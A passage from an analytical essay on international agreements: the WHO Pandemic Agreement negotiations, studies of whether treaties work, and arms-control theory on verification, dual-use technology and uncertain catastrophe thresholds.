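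Slovakia unexpectedly demanded a vote in committee, and the agreement passed by 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. Third World Network (2025), a campaign group, lists Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Russia, Iran and Israel among those that abstained, some because they had not finished their domestic procedures. The full assembly adopted the agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025.

In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need. Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had taken part, which the agreement does not require, 20% would have been 2.2 billion doses, more than twice what COVAX delivered that year.

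The treaty's text, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. A committee would review how members carry out their promises, but it must be "non-punitive" and could only make recommendations. The treaty takes effect after 60 ratifications, but nobody can sign it until members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens.

### Samples in return for vaccines

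Vaccine makers need samples of a new virus or its genetic sequence, and outbreaks often begin in countries that cannot afford the resulting vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of bird flu after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a scheme that trades flu samples for a share of vaccines. The annex would extend that bargain to other diseases.

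*Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes two rival designs that have been under discussion since July. Under the African countries' "federated" model, each country or region keeps its own samples and data. Users register with a central catalogue, analyse the data where it is stored and take away only the results. A manufacturer must first sign a contract with WHO to donate 10% of its products and sell another 10% at cost. Under the European Union's "hybrid" model, physical samples go through a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates, but countries can also publish sequences on other platforms, as scientists already do.

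The EU and others fear that central control would slow research. According to the African proposal, however, a similar European system answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network objects that the hybrid model would let companies obtain sequences anonymously and owe nothing in return.

Both sides have a point. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from the virus's sequence alone, within two days of its release, so any delay in publishing a sequence could lead to more deaths. But once a sequence is public, a company has little reason to sign a contract to get it. Knowledge Ecology International, another campaign group, proposes that governments let a manufacturer sell pandemic products only if it has a contract with WHO, however it obtained the data. Like the trade bans in the ozone treaty, this would use market access as the incentive, and it would work only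 if countries with large markets adopted it.

### The American departure and the talks in late 2026

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026. The US health department's *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* cites WHO's handling of COVID-19, failure to reform and lack of independence as reasons. The United States had been paying about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. Associated Press' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026) reports that it still owes more than $130 million by WHO's count, and that American officials have not settled how to replace lost access to other countries' outbreak data. China now pays the largest dues, but its voluntary giving remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

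The United States is also offering African governments health aid in return for information on pathogens, according to Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement*. Such deals could weaken the annex, because a company that can get this information through the American government needs WHO's system less.

Members missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and extended it by up to a year (WHO, 2026). In September, members were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In October, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against (Arete News, *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen*, 2026).

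The latest round of talks ended on 13 November without an annex. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that members now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly. Ratification would follow and could take years.

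### Verdicts on eradication

For a campaign, the second test is whether it operated in every country where the disease was spreading.

| Test | Smallpox | Malaria | Polio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments adopted the goal | Yes, 1959 | Yes, 1955 | Yes, 1988 |
| Active in the key states | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Those states did their part | Mostly | Mixed | Mostly |
| Less harm than otherwise | Yes | Probably | Yes |
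| Still standing | Yes | No, ended 1969 | Yes, but unfinished |

The smallpox campaign passes the third test despite some cheating, such as Somalia hiding cases in 1976. On the fourth test, smallpox killed about two million people a year in the mid-1960s, but the campaign can't be credited with preventing all of those deaths, since some countries would have eliminated the disease on their own. India's long failure to do so suggests that many would not have. Whether the polio and malaria campaigns count as successes depends on the standard. Both missed their goal, but polio vaccination has spared millions of people from paralysis, and several countries that eliminated malaria have stayed free of it.

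### Verdicts on the outbreak rules

The International Health Regulations pass the first two tests, and their 196 parties include every major power. They fail the third, because governments reported late or ignored the limits on travel restrictions in the emergencies that mattered most. Their effect on harm is unproven. They pass the fifth test, and members strengthened them in 2024, though the United States rejected the changes.

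COVAX passes the first test but fails the second and third, since rich members joined and then bought vaccines ahead of it. It passes the fourth if Gavi's estimate is roughly right. The fifth hardly applies, because COVAX was a temporary scheme.

Governments have adopted the text of the Pandemic Agreement, but five years after they decided to negotiate it, no country has yet been able to sign.

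## What studies of many treaties found

The efforts on nuclear weapons, ozone and smallpox are famous, and famous cases may be unusual, so researchers have also looked for patterns across dozens of agreements. A Canadian-led team concluded in 2022 that treaties outside trade and finance had mostly failed, but political scientists who built two databases of environmental agreements reached more favorable conclusions.

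### A review of 224 studies

Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, spent ten years leading a search for every statistical study of a treaty's effects. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 gave enough detail to combine. The team analysed 53 treaties.

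The studies measured very different things, such as trade, child labour and air pollution, so the team needed a common scale. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), proposed dividing the difference between two groups of countries by the usual variation among countries. If members of a treaty emit 10 units less than non-members, and emissions typically vary by 20 units, the effect is 0.5, which researchers conventionally call moderate. The team would then average the results with a method that allows the true effect to differ from study to study.

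The team used another scale, the Z-statistic, for its final results, according to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. For example, a study that finds a 10% cut in emissions, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, has a Z-statistic of 2.5. Anything above about 2 counts as statistically significant.

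Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect, on average, for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, did better on some social outcomes than treaties written to improve them. Studies found that it reduced child labour and made migration to new member countries easier, two of the largest benefits among those outcomes. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour.

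The choice of scale may have favoured trade. A Z-statistic measures how confident researchers can be that an effect exists, not how large it is. A 2% cut with a standard error of half a point scores 4, higher than the 10% cut above. Four times as much data roughly doubles the score for the same effect, and trade economists often have yearly records for thousands of pairs of countries. But the amount of data can't explain everything. Drabek and Iwasaki combined 1,099 estimates from 41 studies of investment and trade treaties, using a measure that does not grow with the amount of data, and found that every type of treaty was associated with more foreign investment on average. Journals' preference for positive results could still have inflated both findings.

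### Enforcement, size and timing

The team also compared four features of treaties: rules for sharing information, bodies that monitor members, procedures for complaints, and enforcement. They counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked about equally well with or without it.

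The evidence is too thin to support Poirier and Hoffman's conclusion that, without enforcement, new treaties in other fields are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort." Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement, as did 2 of the 5 environmental ones and none of the other 28. So outside trade and finance, the finding compares 2 treaties with 31, and anything else unusual about those 2 could explain the difference. The finding does agree with the history of the ozone treaty, whose trade bans gave countries a reason to join.

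The weak results for monitoring also provide little evidence about whether arms inspections work. Monitoring under a human rights treaty usually means that a committee reads governments' reports on themselves, while arms inspectors may count the warheads on a missile.

Treaties negotiated among a few countries did better than those negotiated among many. Poirier suggests that members of a small group may already think alike or feel more accountable to one another. Large conferences may also have to weaken a text until everyone accepts it. But the successful treaties mostly came from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and the unsuccessful ones from UN agencies and human rights organisations, so it is hard to separate the effect of group size from that of subject.

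Surprisingly, studies that measured a treaty's effect from signature found the largest benefits, while those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman's team infers that negotiations change behaviour more through publicity and contact between officials than through legal obligation. Alternatively, governments may sign when they are already planning to change, in which case the improvement would begin around the signing even if the treaty did nothing.

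### What the sample leaves out

Hoffman's team considered only treaties among more than two countries, although their 2016 plan would have included agreements between two. This excluded SALT I, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START, so the poor result for "security" treaties is not evidence that limits on American and Russian arsenals failed.

The team's summaries for the public do not mention the Montreal Protocol on ozone or the treaties on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Among environmental agreements, Down To Earth names Kyoto and the Sofia Protocol, a 1988 European agreement on nitrogen oxides. The search described in the 2016 plan ended in July 2014, before governments adopted the Paris Agreement and before Fuhrmann and Lupu published their study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

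A treaty also had to suit statistical study, and some of the most important ones do not. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, so there are no outsiders to compare with its members. Nobody has reliable yearly figures on secret germ weapons. The smallpox campaign was not a treaty. Five environmental treaties are also a tiny sample compared with the dataset of 2,280 used in *How environmental treaties contribute to global health governance*.

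### What "no effect" means

When researchers find no significant effect, the treaty may have done nothing, or the data may be too poor to show its effect. Suppose a treaty cuts emissions by 7%, but a study can measure the cut only to within 10 percentage points. The study will typically give a range from a 3% increase to a 17% cut. That range includes zero, so the result is not significant even though the treaty worked.

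An average can also hide a success. If one of five treaties halves the harm it addresses and the other four do nothing, the average cut is 10%. With only five results that differ so much, the margin of error is more than 25 percentage points either way, so a review of the five would report no significant effect.

Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge the difficulty in their text, though not in their title, writing that many of these treaties have either not worked or have had too little rigorous study to show that they did. Later evidence on the Sofia Protocol suggests that too little study is sometimes the reason. By one estimate, ten years after the protocol was introduced, countries that ratified it emitted 18% less nitrogen oxides than a comparison group built from similar countries.

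Human rights treaties had already prompted a similar argument. *Twilight or dark glasses?*, an OpenGlobalRights reply to the law professor Eric Posner, defends the treaties on the grounds that they can help citizens put pressure on their own governments. Responsive governments may not need a treaty, and repressive ones will ignore it, but many governments in between give way only under pressure. An average over all countries makes any effect on this middle group look smaller.

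Another problem is that human rights monitors have become stricter over the years, so a country's rating can fall even when its behaviour has not changed. This matters a great deal for studies of the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Almost every country has joined it, so researchers must rely heavily on comparing earlier years with later ones.

But the critics have not shown that the treaties worked. One study of the Convention against Torture found less torture a year after signature, and another found more. Hoffman's team thinks some authoritarian governments sign for the immediate diplomatic reward and expect no penalty for breaking the treaty. Soviet behaviour under the Biological Weapons Convention is consistent with that explanation.

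### Two databases of environmental agreements

Political scientists use the word "regime" for an agreement together with the rules, meetings and institutions that develop around it. Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues published a comparison of 14 regimes in 2002. Twelve dealt with the environment or the use of natural resources, including the ozone layer, whaling and oil pollution. The other two dealt with satellite communications and nuclear non-proliferation. A second team, led by Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn, built a database of 23 environmental regimes, including those on ozone and climate.

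Both teams asked experts to turn detailed case histories into numbers. For example, an expert might rate how much the countries' interests conflicted on a problem, from 1 (largely in harmony) to 4 (strongly in conflict). Experts also judged how much of any improvement the regime had caused.

*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compared the two projects and found that regimes often made a difference, sometimes a large one. In the second database, states met or exceeded a regime's requirements in 80 instances, and experts judged that the regime had a large effect on the states' behaviour in 52 of those. Among problems that improved considerably under regimes that decided by consensus, experts called the regime's influence very strong in 26% of cases and significant in another 44%.

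Both results cover only cases that went well and estimate how much the regime contributed, so neither is a success rate. If 20 of 100 problems improved and regimes were largely responsible for 14 of those improvements, the success rate would be 14%, not 70%.

In the first project, Miles and colleagues estimated that the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 (95%) when a capable regime dealt with a well-understood problem on which interests did not clash. The odds were 1 to 8 (11%) when a weak regime faced a poorly understood problem on which interests did clash. Conflicting interests alone did not decide the outcome, but results were much worse when the science was also uncertain.

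These figures depend on few independent cases. Miles and colleagues got 37 usable cases from 14 regimes by dividing them into parts and periods. The second team divided its 23 regimes into 92 parts and collected 172 sets of ratings, with two experts rating 80 of the parts. Two experts' ratings of the same part of the whaling regime, for example, are not independent cases because they describe the same events.

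Experts may also give a regime too much credit because they know how it turned out or have spent years studying it. They disagree even about the easiest cases. *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (Young, 2011) notes that some people think countries cut CFCs voluntarily, much as Murdoch and Sandler argued. Kütting's *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* uses the Mediterranean Action Plan, an anti-pollution scheme included in the first project, to argue that such research tends to measure political benefits instead of environmental ones.

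### The Helm–Sprinz score

The economist Carsten Helm and the political scientist Detlef Sprinz proposed a more exact measure in 2000. Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, place the actual outcome on a scale that runs from 0, what would have happened without the agreement, to 1, the best outcome for all the countries together:

score = (actual cut − cut without the agreement) ÷ (best cut − cut without the agreement)

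The imaginary solvent convention reduced emissions from the 200,000 tonnes a year expected without it to 130,000. Suppose the best level for the world, after weighing costs against benefits, is 60,000. The convention achieved 70,000 of the 140,000 tonnes of reductions needed to reach that level, so it scores 0.5. It passes the fourth test but falls short of Barrett's stricter standard.

The score depends heavily on the estimate of emissions without the convention:

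| Emissions without the convention (tonnes) | Avoided | Could have avoided | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 | 0.61 |
| 200,000 | 70,000 | 140,000 | 0.50 |
| 160,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 0.30 |
| 130,000 | 0 | 70,000 | 0 |

The score is least reliable when even the best outcome would have been only slightly better than having no convention. If the best outcome would have lowered emissions by only 20,000 tonnes compared with no convention, an error of 10,000 tonnes in measuring actual emissions would change the score by half the scale. Helm and Sprinz recommend calculating how sensitive the score is to such errors and reporting it with the score.

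They applied the method to two European treaties on acid rain. To estimate what countries would have done anyway, they interviewed experienced policy experts from different groups and averaged the answers. They then used those answers to help work out the best outcome for the countries as a whole. They inferred how much each country values cleaner air from how much pollution it would cut on its own, and weighed those values for all the countries affected against the costs of cutting. A mistake by the experts can therefore distort both ends of the scale.

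Helm and Sprinz found that both treaties helped but fell well short of the best outcome. They called better estimates of the counterfactual probably the most pressing need for any study of this kind. Young saw advantages in a single score that allows comparisons between regimes, but pointed out that regimes can be evaluated in other ways, which Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal accepted in their reply.

### Why the conclusions differ

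The simplest reason is that the researchers studied different agreements. Hoffman's review includes many human rights treaties, in which governments promise to change how they treat their own people. Other governments have little reason to retaliate when one breaks such a promise. The environmental databases leave out these treaties and include regional agreements on rivers, seas and fisheries, where a few neighbours may have a strong common interest.

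Statisticians and experts also handle missing evidence differently. A statistician who cannot distinguish an effect from zero reports no significant effect, while an expert can read the minutes, interview officials and decide that the agreement probably changed a government's mind. The expert's approach makes better use of the evidence on a single case, such as the ozone layer, but leaves more room for wishful thinking.

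Finally, *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of 20 years of research, finds that some researchers define success as solving the problem and others as producing rules or changing behaviour. The verdict on the Kyoto Protocol could therefore depend on the measure used. It did well on compliance, but a statistical review might find no clear effect on emissions, and the treaty's Helm–Sprinz score would be close to zero if the best outcome would have been much deeper cuts.

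The older databases may also make recent diplomacy look more successful than it has been. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a 2025 comment in *Nature* by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater, who think that most environmental treaties have been ineffective and that many were designed for more manageable problems. Their example is the UN talks on plastic pollution, which collapsed in August 2025 after 12 days without progress on a text. None of these samples include such failures, because Hoffman's team and the database builders started from agreements that governments had already made.

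## Which features separated success from failure

Averages over many treaties can't explain why the Montreal Protocol worked so much better than Kyoto, so the table rates twelve main attempts on seven features that might matter. The last column shows whether the harm is lower than it would otherwise have been, which is the fourth test.

| Attempt | Key states | Cost of restraint or effort | Gain from acting alone | Ease of verification | Penalties or payments | Shock beforehand | Leaders | Less harm? |
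|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox campaign | About 30 | Low | Large | Easy | Vaccine, money | None | US, USSR | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | About 10 | Low | Large | Easy | Trade bans, fund | Ozone hole | US | Yes |
| 1963 test ban | 3–5 | Low | Small | Easy | None | Cuban missile crisis | US, USSR | Yes |
| Chemical ban | Dozens | Low | Some | Medium | Trade limits | Iraqi gas attacks | US, USSR | Probably |
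| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Dozens | Low for most | Small | Medium | Sanctions, nuclear aid | Cuban missile crisis | US, USSR | Probably |
| INF Treaty | 2 | Medium | None | Medium | None | None | US, USSR | Probably |
| Paris Agreement | About 10 | Each state chooses | Some | Easy | Aid | None | US, China | Probably, a little |
| Biological ban | Dozens | Low for most | Some | Hard | None | None | US, Britain | Unproven |
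| Health Regulations | Nearly all | High for the reporting state | None | Hard | None | SARS | None | Unproven |
| SALT I | 2 | Low | None | Easy | None | None | US, USSR | Probably not |
| Kyoto Protocol | About 10 | High for the US | None | Easy | Weak penalty | None | EU | Doubtful |
| Baruch Plan | 2 | High | None | Hard | Penalties without a veto | Hiroshima | US | No |

These ratings are rough judgments. A state gains from acting alone if its own restraint or effort would leave it better off even when the others do nothing. Verification is "medium" where inspectors could verify compliance but satellites, air samples and statistics would not be enough.

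Cost to key states and difficulty of verification best distinguish the attempts that passed from those that did not. None of the three attempts with a high cost for a key state passed, while seven of the other nine passed or probably passed. The counts are the same for the three attempts with hard verification and the other nine.

However, an agreement can be easy to accept because it requires little of its members. SALT I left warheads unlimited, and the Paris Agreement lets each country write its own pledge. The smallpox campaign and the Montreal Protocol are more impressive because they cost little compared with what they achieved. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise attributes restraint on chemical and biological weapons to their low military value, though the Soviet germ programme is an obvious exception.

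Penalties and payments seem to matter more when many states take part. The 1963 test ban and the INF Treaty had neither, but each side could respond to cheating by testing or building missiles again. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that states generally rely on this kind of reciprocity to enforce arms control. The threat of retaliation weakens as the number of countries grows, as in Barrett's Great Lakes example. The smallpox campaign, the Montreal Protocol, the chemical weapons ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty all needed many countries to take part and offered them money, technology or trade. Wasil and colleagues point out that the nuclear and chemical agencies also help members with peaceful uses of the technology.

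The number of key states has no clear link to the results. Two of the three attempts that needed only two states did not pass, although Hoffman's team found that treaties among a few countries did better on average. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that the right number depends on the danger. They recommend many parties when a threat could come from anywhere and compliance places little burden on most states, and two parties when a state is worried about one rival's weapons.

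Attempts that followed a visible shock did only slightly better than the rest. Four of those six passed, compared with three of the other six. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that it took the Cuban missile crisis to make the danger of nuclear war vivid, and that nothing comparable has happened since. But Weisiger doubts that just any scare would be enough. Soviet officials may have mistaken Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, for preparation for an attack, and it isn't obvious to Weisiger that this or other near-accidents made governments keener to negotiate.

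The United States had a leading role in all seven attempts that passed. It shared the lead with the Soviet Union or China in six of them, and led the ozone talks largely on its own. It also led three of the five attempts that did not pass. In a treaty between two rivals, the leaders are the only parties, so saying that they led means little more than that they both agreed.

### The transparency–security trade-off

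Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer the most developed account of why verification matters. They argue that both sides in an arms race would be better off agreeing on the same balance of power and spending less. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why they don't agree, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. But those inspectors would also see things unrelated to the treaty, such as gaps in the country's defences.

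Their model has two states, one that could arm and one that wants to prevent it. The first state will keep its promise not to arm if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The symbols mean the following:

- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the value that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or war. It is also the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward.
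- G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than if the other side caught and punished it.
- k is the cost of one period of arming.
- δ, a number below 1, is the weight that states give to the next period compared with the present one.

The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right-hand side is the expected profit. A cheater forfeits the reward if the weapon works, because everyone then learns of it, or if the weapon is not ready and the monitoring state notices the attempt.

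An example with invented numbers shows why faster arming requires closer monitoring. Let S be 20, G be 100, k be 1 and δ be 0.9.

| Chance that arming succeeds in one period (λ) | Expected profit from cheating | Detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 15% |
| 10% | 8 | 38% |
| 20% | 17 | 93% |

When arming becomes four times as fast, the monitoring state must be about six times as likely to catch it. The example holds S and G fixed, though in practice both could change with the speed of arming. A larger G also requires a higher chance of detection. A limit of a hundred warheads therefore needs less monitoring than a complete ban, since one hidden warhead matters less to a country that already has a hundred.

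If spies and satellites provide enough detection, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the arming state has to admit inspectors, and both states must prefer keeping the deal to breaking it. The monitoring state could use what its inspectors saw to help it attack or arm itself, while the other state could expel the inspectors and build the weapon. If what the two states could get in these ways adds up to more than the deal is worth to them together, no division of the benefits will satisfy both.

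Each state therefore sets a limit on monitoring. In the middle row of the table, detection must be at least 38%. If the inspected state can safely allow inspections that give 60% detection, any level from 38% to 60% would work, but no deal is possible if it can safely allow only 30%.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. But they assume that monitors never raise false alarms. Frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain because a state may be punished even when it complies. They are a serious problem in monitoring biological weapons.

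Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off, as they did with the narrower inspections of the INF Treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. Coe and Vaynman also suggest better sensors, or a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. But both sides must trust the inspectorate to keep everything else secret.

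Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. It had reason not to cooperate, because the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow the government and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors also needed to see Saddam's palaces and the offices of the agency that had hidden the weapons programmes, which was also responsible for his personal safety. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

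Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and entered presidential palaces, but the United States still invaded four months later. Coe and Vaynman therefore go too far in concluding that there would have been no war in 2003 without this trade-off.

### Battleships, armies and aircraft

The period between the world wars gives a better test, because the same governments tried to limit several kinds of weapon. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of the leading powers' large warships. The treaties did not need inspections, and had none, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty accepted that a small excess in tonnage might escape notice, but thought a large one "would be readily detected".

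Governments also discussed limits on armies and aircraft, but agreed on none. A country with conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as Allied inspectors did in Germany after the First World War.

Britain itself refused to accept inspectors because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had promised to help defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown France how little help Britain could give. American officials worried that inspections would show Japan how weakly the United States defended the Philippines.

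The trade-off is probably only part of the explanation. France wanted to stay stronger than Germany on land, and inspections would not have removed that conflict. Battleships were also so expensive that governments had an unusually strong reason to limit them. The naval treaties held back spending on large warships for more than a decade, although countries kept arming in other ways. The treaties broke down in the mid-1930s after political changes in Germany and Japan, not because a navy had hidden a fleet.

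### Twenty-four weapons technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask whether the nature of a technology makes arms control easier or harder. Almost every weapon has some civilian relative, so they don't simply divide technologies into dual-use and military. They rate each one on two questions:

- Can outsiders easily tell its military use from its civilian use? A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a uranium enrichment plant can serve either purpose.
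- How widely do the armed forces and the economy use it? Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Inspectors at a drone factory might learn a great deal.

A deal needs more monitoring when a technology's military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart, and monitoring is more dangerous to the inspected state when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. They counted 29 episodes because some of the technologies changed character over time.

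| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell military from civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970 and early spacecraft. Agreements on both. | 6 episodes. Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but none on early long-range rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. |
| Many uses | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft, tanks and artillery. Limits of some kind in most. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since 1970. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. |

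Vaynman and Volpe call the lower right-hand cell the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall there. In the lower left-hand cell, states usually protected their secrets by relying on their own intelligence gathering or by restricting where and when inspectors could go.

Spacecraft provide the best evidence because they moved from one cell to another while the main rivals stayed the same. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could tell what most Soviet ones were for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses were coming to depend on satellites.

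The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all failed. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites. Worsening relations may also have contributed to the failures, but they did not prevent the INF Treaty.

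The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest exception to the pattern. Vaynman and Volpe count it in favour of their theory because the treaty has never had adequate verification. This is reasonable if the theory is about which agreements work, but not if it is about which ones states sign. The theory predicted modest prospects in the upper right-hand cell, and three agreements in six episodes fits that prediction, but so would almost any other result.

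Vaynman and Volpe also define "agreement" generously. They count partial limits, and the agreements on airships, railcars and torpedoes were terms that the winners of a war imposed on the losers. But they made their test harder by excluding components such as microprocessors, which states had little reason to limit. Most of these components would have fallen in the dead zone and had no agreements.

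### Changes of government

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that arms control is more likely when domestic politics makes other governments less sure what a country will do. New leaders, cabinet changes and public unrest all create this uncertainty. These changes could explain why talks succeed a few years after they failed, since a weapon's physical properties usually change too slowly to be the reason.

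Greater uncertainty about a rival's behavior can make a formal agreement worthwhile in two ways. Suppose a government is 90% sure its rival would cheat, so it sees no point in talking. If the rival gets a new leader and the figure falls to 60%, the government still expects cheating, but a deal with intensive inspections may now be worth the risk. Or suppose the government is 90% sure its rival will show restraint, so an informal understanding is enough. If unrest in the rival country lowers the figure to 60%, a written agreement with light reporting becomes a sensible precaution.

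The INF Treaty fits the first pattern. American officials were unsure what Gorbachev intended, and his advisers were trying to judge how far the Iran–Contra scandal and defeat in the 1986 congressional elections had weakened Reagan.

Vaynman has collected about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states in that time. The sample is far larger than twelve famous attempts, though it includes terms imposed on defeated countries, such as the Treaty of Versailles. A few hand-picked cases would prove little, because leaders change so often that many agreements will follow an upheaval by chance.

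Political change can also destroy agreements. The United States rejected Kyoto and announced it would leave the ABM Treaty, the Iran deal, the Paris Agreement and WHO, each time within two years of a new president taking office. These cases don't refute Vaynman's argument, which is about how agreements get made, but a forecaster who thinks a change of leader makes an agreement more likely should also consider the risk that the next leader will abandon it.

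### Known and unknown thresholds

The historical record contains few cases in which states knew exactly where disaster would begin. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied how such knowledge affects behavior by having 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game for real money in groups of ten.

Each student could buy up to 10 cheap chips at €0.10 and 10 expensive ones at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a "catastrophe" cost each member €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. Then they all bought their chips at the same time.

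Ten groups knew both the threshold and the size of the loss. Another ten knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Of these 20 groups, 18 avoided the catastrophe. In the other 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked it after the students had bought their chips. None of these groups avoided the catastrophe. They bought fewer than 80 chips on average, about half of what they had pledged.

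The incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the group is one chip short, a member can prevent a €15 loss by spending €1. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs €1 and returns €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the ten members together, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

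A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. By this reasoning, cooperation should become possible once the range is less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction with ten groups at each of five levels of uncertainty:

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
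|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that the two papers probably share these groups. The three rows between them are new and suggest that modest improvements in scientific knowledge may not change behaviour at all.

Real negotiators meet repeatedly and may learn more as they go. To reflect this, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 240 people play a similar game in groups of six over ten rounds (*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 2025). For some groups, the threshold could initially be anywhere from $0 to $240, and a warning halfway through narrowed that range. Narrowing it to $108–132 increased cooperation, though not reliably, and narrowing it only to $84–156 did not help. They also cite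 earlier research in which people cooperated more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was none.

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett writes that when countries know the threshold for a catastrophe, the danger of crossing it enforces their agreement. Eradication campaigns come closest to that situation, since everyone knows that the target is zero cases. But the malaria and polio campaigns had the same target as the smallpox campaign and have not eradicated those diseases, so a known threshold is not enough. It is also not necessary, because countries protected the ozone layer without one. Barrett and Dannenberg credit the Montreal Protocol's trade bans with enforcing that agreement.

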